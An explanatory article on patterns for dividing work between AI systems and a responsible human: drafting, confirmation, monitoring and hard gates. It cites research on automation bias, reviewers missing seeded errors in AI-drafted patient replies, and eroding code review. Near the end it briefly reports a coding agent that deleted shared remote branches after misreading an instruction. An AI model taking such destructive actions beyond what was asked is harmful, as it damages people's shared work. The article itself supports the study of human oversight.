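# Dividing work between an AI and a named human owner: drafting, confirming, monitoring and hard checkpoints

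## Four ways to divide a task between an AI and a person

Organisations now give AI systems some of the work that affects other people, such as letters to patients, payments, legal filings and software changes. Many of these systems are built on large language models, programs that generate text in response to a request. Some are AI agents, which also take actions such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. When a person still has to answer for the result, that person's part is usually called human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

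That definition covers both a doctor who rewrites an AI's letter line by line and a technician who glances at a screen while an agent works through the night. The mistakes each person can catch, and what others can fairly hold them responsible for, depend on how the work is divided between them and the AI.

Most arrangements follow one of four patterns or mix several. In draft-and-review, the AI produces a document or a code change, and a person edits it and releases it under their own name. In propose-and-confirm, the AI suggests a specific action and carries it out only if a person says yes. In monitor-and-respond, the AI acts without asking, while a person watches and can interrupt, correct or reverse its actions. In gate-and-block, the system stops the work at a set point until a required condition is met or a person takes a required action.

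### The named owner

Each pattern has a named owner, a specific person rather than a team, who must answer for the work no matter who or what produced it. A doctor is the named owner of a prescription, and an engineer is the named owner of the change she merges into her company's code.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to start from the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect (a merge, a deployment, a message to a customer) and to name the person or role that owns it. Without an owner, staff can escalate a doubtful case, but nobody above them can make an accountable decision. Naming a role is enough only if someone can later find out who held it that day. Naming an owner doesn't settle much by itself, since the same work notes that listing people in an escalation table does not maintain their skill.

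The owner doesn't have to be the person operating the system. For example, a nurse may press the button for an action the doctor is responsible for. The owner, who is always human, also differs from the "user" in the technical literature. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, so one agent can be the user of another.

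### The patterns in a clinic

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system handles messages from patients. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes that she has an infection. The antibiotic that the clinic usually gives for it can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin, but the AI overlooks this interaction and chooses it anyway. The patient's doctor is the named owner of the reply and of any prescription.

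- Under draft-and-review, the AI writes the reply and the prescription, and the doctor reads both, changes what is wrong and sends them under her name.
- Under propose-and-confirm, the AI shows her a single action, "prescribe this antibiotic for seven days", and sends the order to the pharmacy only if she presses yes.
- Under monitor-and-respond, the AI answers the patient and places the order at once, while the doctor follows the orders on a screen and can cancel one before the pharmacy hands out the tablets.
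- Under gate-and-block, the AI prepares the order, and the prescribing software holds it back until the doctor has changed the drug or a pharmacist has approved the combination.

These arrangements differ in who produces the content, whose act releases it, what happens to the work if the person does nothing (the default on silence), and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Pattern | Who produces the content | Whose act releases it | Default on silence | Can anyone undo the result? |
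|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-and-review | The AI writes, the owner edits | The owner's, by sending, signing or merging | The draft stays where it is | Depends on the work: a code change is easy to revert, a letter is not |
| Propose-and-confirm | The AI; the person answers yes or no | The person's yes, after which the AI acts | The action does not happen | Depends on the action |
| Monitor-and-respond | The AI | Nobody's; the AI goes ahead | The work goes ahead | Someone must be able to stop or reverse it in time, or the watching cannot help the case at hand |
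| Gate-and-block | The AI, a person or both | The system's, once the condition or human act is in place | The work stays stopped | Often not, which is a common reason for having the gate |

If the person does not respond, the work stops in every pattern except monitor-and-respond. The person can fix a bad draft in draft-and-review but can only reject a bad proposal in propose-and-confirm. Propose-and-confirm and gate-and-block differ in what guarantees the stop. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, distinguishes checkpoints that the application's specification requires from reviews that the coordinating software requests during a run, for instance because costs are rising or behaviour looks unusual. Only the required checkpoint is a gate in the sense used here, because a requested review happens only if the software detects a reason for it. Gates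 range in strength from a warning that the recipient can override alone to a stop that she cannot.

What happens when the person doesn't respond often depends on a setting that somebody chose or left unchanged. According to HiveMQ's documentation page *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent executes every action immediately, without requesting approval, unless the customer configures it otherwise. If the customer keeps that default, the arrangement is monitor-and-respond when somebody is watching the agent, and otherwise no person takes part.

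An unanswered request is also hard to interpret afterwards. A doctor who didn't respond may have judged that a colleague should decide, or she may have missed the request because she was at lunch. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for records of joint work, therefore requires records to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout or a failure.

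Whether anyone can undo the result may change within hours. The doctor can cancel the order until the pharmacy dispenses the tablets, but once the patient has swallowed them, the doctor can only treat the consequences. A weekly review of the AI's prescriptions would come too late for this patient, though it could lead the clinic to change the system before it writes more prescriptions.

### Other names for the same arrangements

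The four names are not standard, and the more common vocabulary describes a person's position relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves every decision, from a person on the loop, who watches and steps in when something looks exceptional, and a person over the loop, who sets the goals and checks results in bulk. Draft-and-review, propose-and-confirm and any gate that needs a human act all put the person in the loop, while monitor-and-respond puts them on it. None of the four puts the person over the loop, because a person in that position does not handle individual pieces of work. Writers on air power make a similar distinction in older terms. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* contrasts "management by consent" with "management by exception".

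However, people use the loop terms loosely. Mitchell and colleagues count even labelling data as being in the loop, and trace the phrase to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that the same words cover an annotator whom a learning system keeps asking for labels and a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They replace the spatial picture with a causal test, under which a human is in the loop if and only if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default, but the human can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. They call the in-the-loop human a "gate" and the on-the-loop human a "switch".

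Their test is the clearest available, and it agrees with the default on silence. Their "gate" differs slightly from gate-and-block because it covers every arrangement that needs a human act, including draft-and-review, but excludes a gate that opens when an automatic test passes.

Engineers who build agents tend to speak of approval gates, and here one label can hide several patterns. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, list three arrangements under that heading:

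- Pre-execution approval pauses the agent before each consequential action and asks for a yes, which is propose-and-confirm.
- Post-execution review lets the agent act and shows the result before the system commits it or continues. If the person can edit that result, this is close to draft-and-review.
- Escalation triggers let the agent run alone until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halt it for human input.

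*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, then let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a human. In the terms used here, the gate combines a block, unsupervised action and propose-and-confirm. In hospital software, a gate that the clinician cannot click past is usually called a hard stop.

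Feng and colleagues instead name the arrangements after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, in order of rising autonomy for the agent. The collaborator can edit the agent's work directly, so this role is closest to draft-and-review. The consultant can comment and ask for changes but may be unable to edit the output or take over, so this role has no exact match among the four patterns. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the approver signs off in specified risky situations and the observer can only monitor. An observer who cannot intervene falls short of monitor-and-respond. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step.

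### Levels of automation

Researchers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced the ten levels of automation used in human-factors research. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints the simplified wording that Sheridan published in 1992. The middle column of the table below paraphrases that wording, and the right-hand column shows where the patterns fall on the scale.

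| Level | What the computer does | Nearest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or narrows them to a few | None; the human still makes the choice and does the work |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Draft-and-review |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Propose-and-confirm |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Monitor-and-respond |
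| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Monitor-and-respond, if the human can still reverse the act |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Monitor-and-respond only for a human who keeps asking |
| 9–10 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides, or ignores the human altogether | None |

Drafting fits level 4 only loosely, because the scale concerns the choice of an action, whereas a reader can rewrite a draft. Gate-and-block has no row in the table because a level describes how much the computer does, while a gate applies at a single point in the work. For example, an agent may run at level 7 all day and reach a gate only when it tries to prescribe.

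The steps between rows are also uneven. Baum and Laux point out that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, from having to approve an action before it happens to having to object to stop it.

A single ladder also hides differences in automation within a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The clinic's draft-and-review looks cautious because the doctor does the sending, but the AI has already gathered the facts from the record, interpreted the symptoms and picked the drug. If its summary leaves out the warfarin, the doctor sends the draft relying on incomplete information. Withholding information can also be deliberate and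 sensible. Inagaki describes cockpits that hold back the engine-fire bell during take-off until the aircraft has climbed to, for example, 400 feet.

A low level of automation also doesn't always leave more room for judgement or make a system safer. The collision-avoidance system in airliners is at level 4 because it only advises pilots ("climb, climb, climb"), but Inagaki notes that they should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots reacted at once to a terrain warning but left the speed brake extended. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash.

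### Cases on the border

Suppose a doctor clicks "Send" on the AI's reply to a patient without changing a word. If she could have edited the text, the arrangement is still draft-and-review, and she has released the letter as her own. If she could only send or discard it, the arrangement is propose-and-confirm, whatever the vendor calls it. A doctor who never edits uses a review screen as a confirmation prompt and loses the benefit of editing.

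A confirmation that times out is easier to classify. If the prompt expires after ten minutes and the order lapses, silence still counts as a refusal, and the arrangement remains propose-and-confirm. If the order instead goes to the pharmacy, the doctor has a veto and the arrangement is monitor-and-respond, even though she sees the same request for approval in both cases. The record should then show that nobody objected, rather than that the doctor approved.

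A required sign-off doesn't protect patients if the person responsible would approve anything. For example, a pharmacist might have to sign off every combination of warfarin with an interacting drug and never have declined one. By Baum and Laux's test this is still a true gate, because the orders would stop if the pharmacist fell ill. The test counts the human as in the loop wherever the process requires an endorsement, however routine it has become. This classification describes the human's causal role and doesn't show whether the pharmacist is thinking. An approval is nominal when it involves no evaluation that could have led to refusal, and every pattern that calls for a human act can produce nominal approvals.

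A whole job rarely fits one pattern, so the four questions apply to each step separately. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The clinic's AI might likewise book appointments while the doctor monitors it, draft letters for her, and wait for her approval before issuing any prescription.

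### Automation bias, habituation and detection rate

Each pattern assumes that the person will notice when the AI is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook problems it didn't flag, without checking independently. The doctor shows this bias if she approves the antibiotic because the AI chose it, or if she doesn't look for drug interactions because the AI flagged none.

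Habituation is paying less attention to a prompt or warning because it keeps appearing. If the software warns the doctor of drug interactions forty times a day and nearly all of the interactions are harmless, she may close a serious warning about warfarin by reflex. With AI agents, this is commonly called approval fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as users no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Habituation does not require trust, so a doctor who thinks poorly of the AI can still stop reading its prompts.

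Monitoring is difficult for a related reason: long stretches pass with nothing to correct. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces where operators had very high responsibility but very little to do.

The detection rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that a reviewer catches. In an invented example, the AI proposes 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of which are dangerous, and the doctor refuses 15 of those 20 and nothing else. Her detection rate is 75 per cent, and her approval rate, which is what most software would log, is 98.5 per cent. A perfect reviewer would have approved 98 per cent, and one who never read anything would have approved 100 per cent, so the clinic could hardly use its approval log to tell the three reviewers apart.

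## Reviewing and signing what an AI has drafted

A doctor who signs an AI's draft has to read it, compare it with its sources, notice what is wrong or missing, edit it and release it. The clinic's software can record her edits and when she releases the draft, but the earlier steps leave little trace, and the share of errors and omissions she catches depends on them.

In the case of the patient on warfarin, the doctor can tell from reading the AI's reply whether it is clear and polite, and whether it contradicts anything she already knows. To learn whether the antibiotic is safe, she has to check the draft against the patient's medication list. She can easily skip that check because the draft looks just as finished without it. Some lawyers have skipped the same kind of check, and courts have sanctioned them for citing cases that an AI invented.

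Review works best when the reader has something definite to check the draft against. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on software that turns spoken consultations into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers of such notes can check them against what the speaker said. One system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, a mistake that the clinician who gave the instruction could recognise on reading it. Checking still takes time, and in simulations clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

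A reply to a patient has no such original, so the doctor has to compare the draft with the patient's message, the record and her own idea of a good answer.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

According to O'Kane and colleagues, omissions may be particularly difficult to identify in AI-drafted notes because a reader can find one only if she already has in mind what a complete reply would contain. By contrast, she can look for false statements by asking whether each sentence is true.

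Omissions are also the more common error in such notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite findings that 1.47 per cent of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45 per cent of transcript sentences had content missing from the note. The inventions were more often serious, since 44 per cent of them could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 per cent of the omissions. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.65 per cent of note sentences with a serious invention and 0.58 per cent of transcript sentences with a serious omission. Since a transcript usually has more sentences than the note, a reviewer who looks only for false statements may miss half or more of the serious errors.

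In direct comparisons, the AI systems omitted less than clinicians did and added more that was irrelevant or untrue. But a doctor who reviews an AI's draft may never learn that something was left out, a decision she would have made herself if she had written the note.

AI drafts of replies to patients often leave out questions that a clinician would ask. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' replies with drafts by language models. The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies and about medication in 30 per cent. Models without special adaptation asked about symptoms in 2 per cent of their drafts and about medication in 5 per cent. However, 89 per cent of these models' drafts contained a medical assessment, compared with 34 per cent of the clinicians' replies.

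*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of this research, describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. In its draft reply, the AI told her that the medication might require some changes to her diet, whereas a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could check every sentence of that draft, find nothing false and still send a poor reply. Similarly, if a draft omits the question "What other medicines do you take?", the clinic's doctor gets no reminder of the warfarin.

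### How a draft anchors its reader

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number, answer or version to pull later judgements towards itself. An AI's draft reply to a patient can anchor the doctor reviewing it by supplying content that she wouldn't have chosen. She also tends to ask whether the draft is acceptable, rather than what the patient needs, which is what she would ask if she were writing from scratch. Many replies that she would never have written are still acceptable.

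Fluent prose makes this worse, because readers often treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking, and AI drafts tend to read well even when their content is wrong. In the research that O´Kane and colleagues reviewed, AI-written notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy.

Most of the evidence that drafts anchor the people reviewing them is indirect. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one of them, Chen and colleagues gave radiation oncologists 100 invented patient messages. With AI help, the doctors' replies became longer and more alike. Anchoring could explain this, but so could doctors recognising good content and keeping it. The difference matters because about 7 per cent of the AI drafts in that study posed a risk of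 severe harm or death.

The same review covers a trial in a working clinic. Physicians there kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed much of the substance, so if anchoring occurred, it didn't stop them from editing.

Stronger evidence comes from older tools that gave a conclusion rather than a draft. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in a tenth. Drafts could have a larger effect, because a page of plausible advice is harder to question than a one-word diagnosis, but the study can't establish that.

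### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate by placing known faults, or seeded errors, among normal items. Biro and colleagues used this approach in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

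- The name of a medication contained a typing error.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. Only one physician corrected all four, while the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply with an error still in it.

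Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in place. A log of edits would have made these physicians look attentive, but an edit shows only that the reviewer found something to improve, and that may have been just the greeting.

The average miss rate was barely above the lowest rate for any single draft, so the two missed emergencies can't have been much harder to catch than the typing error and the outdated advice. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that omissions are harder to spot, though four errors are too few to test it. In both emergencies, the draft contained a wrong interpretation as well as an omission, and a reader could have objected to the interpretation. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians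 flagged the child's ketoacidosis.

The physicians nevertheless liked the tool. In the survey afterwards, 95 per cent agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90 per cent that they were trustworthy, 80 per cent that they reduced mental effort and 75 per cent that they were safe to use. The lowest figure PcMED Project reports is 70 per cent, for accuracy. Yet 95 per cent of these physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply, so a hospital would have learned very little about the drafts' safety by asking its doctors.

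Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts contributed to the problem. Fourteen of the 18 had no significant error, and a reader who sees one sound draft after another may become less careful. If so, a more accurate AI would make fewer errors, but reviewers could catch a smaller share of them.

The study tested only twenty physicians from one hospital system on four errors, with no patient at risk. They all worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. But the failures were so widespread that a larger sample probably wouldn't make this kind of review look reliable.

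### Why clinicians discard most drafts and still miss errors

In working clinics, people use these tools far less than the survey answers suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals, including support staff, at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The overall rate of use was 19.4 per cent. It rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

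Other hospitals had similar experiences. Hu and colleagues review trials in working clinics that found rates of use between 12 and 36 per cent. In one of these trials, clinicians sent only 2.6 per cent of the drafts with little or no editing. A later overview, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found that adoption was low in real-world pilots and that drafts nearly always needed editing before they were sent.

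These clinicians seem choosy and Biro's physicians seem credulous, but the two findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. A clinician at work first glances at the draft and decides whether to start from it. She may reject it because it is too long or has the wrong tone, or because the message needs no reply. In New York, physicians favoured shorter drafts, and the system produced a draft for every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. If she starts from the draft, she then has to check whether it is true and complete, which most of Biro's physicians failed to do.

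In an invented example, an AI drafts 1,000 replies, 40 of them faulty. The clinicians discard 800 for their length or tone and use the other 200, about 8 of which are faulty. If they miss two-thirds of these, they send about 5 faulty replies, or 2.7 per cent of the drafts they used. Had they used all 1,000, they would have sent about 27 faulty replies, the same proportion. Discarding drafts for these reasons puts fewer patients at risk, but it doesn't make the remaining drafts safer.

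The calculation assumes that clinicians discard good and faulty drafts at the same rate. In practice they reject some drafts because they notice a mistake, so their first glance should filter out some faulty ones. But it would mostly catch obvious errors and miss the fluent, plausible ones that are hardest to catch later. If clinicians use few of the drafts, that is therefore only weak evidence that they review them carefully.

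Reading a draft only to throw it away also takes time. The New York drafts cut the time to answer a message by 6.76 per cent, or about 20 seconds according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but staff needed slightly more steps in the inbox. In one trial that Hu and colleagues cover, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their messages were longer.

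Seegmiller and colleagues tried to estimate how much editing the drafts would need. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, used about 144,000 to train models and drew their test sets from the rest. The hospital did not allow the models to handle live messages, so the researchers could not test the drafts with clinicians at work. They used another model to compare each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and count what the clinician would have to delete or add to turn the draft into that reply.

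The resulting score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of her own reply that the draft already contains. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing work. If a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match, she would delete eight sentences and write three. Precision is then 0.2, recall is 0.4, and the score is about 0.27.

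The best models in the study scored only 0.25 and 0.26, about the same as another clinician's reply treated as a draft (0.24). Doctors differ so much in what they would write to the same patient that heavy editing may reflect a doctor's preferences as much as the AI's mistakes. The amount of editing is therefore a bad measure of how many errors a reviewer has caught.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that a doctor who has to edit 75 per cent of a message may spend more effort than if she had written it herself. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when she has to edit less than 30 per cent. If his percentages are comparable with the study's score, even the best models leave her about three-quarters of the work, which is close to the point where he thinks a draft stops saving effort.

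The method also assumes that the clinician knows what reply she wants. The study's clinicians knew because they had already written their own replies without a draft. A clinician who starts from a draft may never form her own reply, in which case she will edit much less than the score predicts.

### Clearer displays of an agent's work

When reviewers miss errors, one response is to show them more of how the AI reached its result. AI agents often come with a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether traces help people find errors, in three studies of twelve people each using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

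They began by watching how people used the existing display. The participants, all employees of a large technology firm, ran three tasks at once and had to make sure the results were right. They ended with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizer recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it without checking the basket itself, which contained two. In most of the recipe failures, the agent missed recipes because it hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen.

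Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the next study tested three shorter displays of a finished task and asked people to judge whether the agent's answer was correct. People found the most errors with a display showing the task's requirements, fewer with one built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A sensible-looking plan seems to have persuaded them much as a fluent draft might, even though the agent could have carried out any of its steps badly.

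The last study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Such a list should especially help with omissions, because an unmet requirement appears as a gap. Participants took less time to find errors (Hedges' g = −0.65, a difference measured in standard deviations), but their overall accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

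The study had only twelve participants, so all three estimates are rough, and it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, because confident reviewers sign work that doubtful ones might recheck or show to a colleague. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual practice of summarising an agent's plan and steps creates "an illusion of accountability". The speed-up is still useful because reviewers could use the time they save to check the underlying sources, but the interface doesn't require them to.

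### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

The studies so far gave each reviewer a fixed amount of work. In practice, AI also increases the amount to review, and software companies keep the best records of the effects. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges them. The developer who submits an AI-written change is normally its named owner, and the colleague is a second reader.

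*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which the company reached in the tenth month. By the end of the period, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

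| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for close reading and to have handled the extra work by approving it. With twice as many of these approvals, it is unlikely that everyone still had as much time for each change, though some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found no problems.

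Despite this, the company's usual indicators changed little. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

Like the clinic's approval log, a stable merge rate is almost no evidence of how well people review changes. The rate of reversals is better evidence, because if lenient review had let through many changes that soon broke something, developers would have had to undo them. He and colleagues therefore reasonably take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

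The reversal rate, the share of changes that developers later undo, can stay the same even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. It is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of changes that are faulty, the share of those faults that reviewers miss, and the share of missed faults that someone later notices and reverses. Suppose that at first 10 per cent of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them. Faulty changes that get through then make up 4 per cent of all changes, and if developers eventually undo half of these, the reversal rate is 2 per cent. Now suppose the AI improves, so that only 6 per cent of changes are faulty, but overloaded reviewers catch only a third of them. Again 4 per cent get through, and if developers still undo half, the reversal rate remains 2 per cent, although the share of faults that reviewers catch has nearly halved.

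If the share of faulty changes that get through stays the same while the total number of changes triples, three times as many faulty ones reach the product. Some will cause trouble only after months, and others will make the code harder to maintain without ever visibly failing. Counting reversals and quick fixes would miss both kinds. He and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and add that the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes.

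AI-written code did not lose more human attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to receive a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. Reviewers who engaged with AI-written code seem to have looked at it at least as closely as other code. Human attention declined because the overall volume led the company to route more work through automated review and approval.

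Review is more uneven in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests throughout the period, and the rate for those with traces of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests a few very productive people account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a human working with an AI closed without any explicit review. Two-thirds of them came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and projects approved these faster than similar work by core members.

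None of these records shows how carefully developers read their own AI-written code before submitting it. That care matters more as colleagues review fewer changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests ended up with no review by a human colleague, so the developer who submitted the change was the only person who might have read it. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

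## Confirming the actions an AI proposes

A doctor who reviews a draft has the whole text, but in propose-and-confirm she may have only one line, such as "prescribe this antibiotic for seven days", and two buttons. To answer well, she has to predict how the order will affect this patient. She didn't choose the drug, so she hasn't gone through the medication list as she might have while choosing it. The request may also arrive during another patient's appointment.

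### What a yes-or-no question asks of a person

Most research on approval requests concerns software developers, because coding agents commonly ask before they run a command, a typed instruction that may delete files, install programs or send data elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to her files. Even a command as short as "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the script contains, so a developer doesn't know what she is approving unless she opens the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the approver the least information.

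Developers respond by checking some requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort if the prompt shows what the action will do, but prompts don't always show this. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one result and watched the agent do something else.

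Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully don't reliably take the same care with the actions it proposes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, from connecting to the internet to reading files that contain passwords. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

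Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Perhaps developers who approve freely also run into more problems. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change) were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. These are self-reported habits, and approving a harmless web search without reading the request is no mistake, so neither survey shows how many dangerous requests people approve.

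### One action, a batch or a whole plan

A person can approve a single action, a batch of similar actions or a whole plan, and needs to know different things in each case.

When the AI asks the owner to confirm each action separately, she can stop any of them. But she has to answer many questions and gets little sense of how the actions fit together. This makes it hard to judge an action such as deleting a folder, which may be the right last step in one task but do serious damage in another.

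Batch confirmation lets a person approve many items at once. The clinic's doctor might renew 50 prescriptions with a single click, which is fine unless one of the patients has started taking warfarin since the last renewal. She can find that patient only by checking the items one at a time, which is the work she hoped to save. Some software also has a "don't ask again" button, which approves actions that the AI hasn't proposed yet. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of people who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, have either clicked that option for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

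When people approve a plan, they judge a sequence of steps before the AI starts. They answer once, usually read ordinary language instead of code, and can still redirect the work with little effort. However, a plan describes what the AI intends to do without specifying the commands it will run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work stored on a shared server. If a developer had approved a plan with the step "clean up old branches", she couldn't have told whether the agent meant her own copies or everyone's.

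A rejection can also be ambiguous, because a developer who rejects a command may object to that command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let her say which. Otherwise the agent may propose a different command with the same effect, and she has to notice that it does what she just refused.

The timing of confirmation also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the agents then in use typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the final result. Checking at the end works for a spreadsheet, which the user can still correct, but not for an email that the agent has already sent. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming once at the end.

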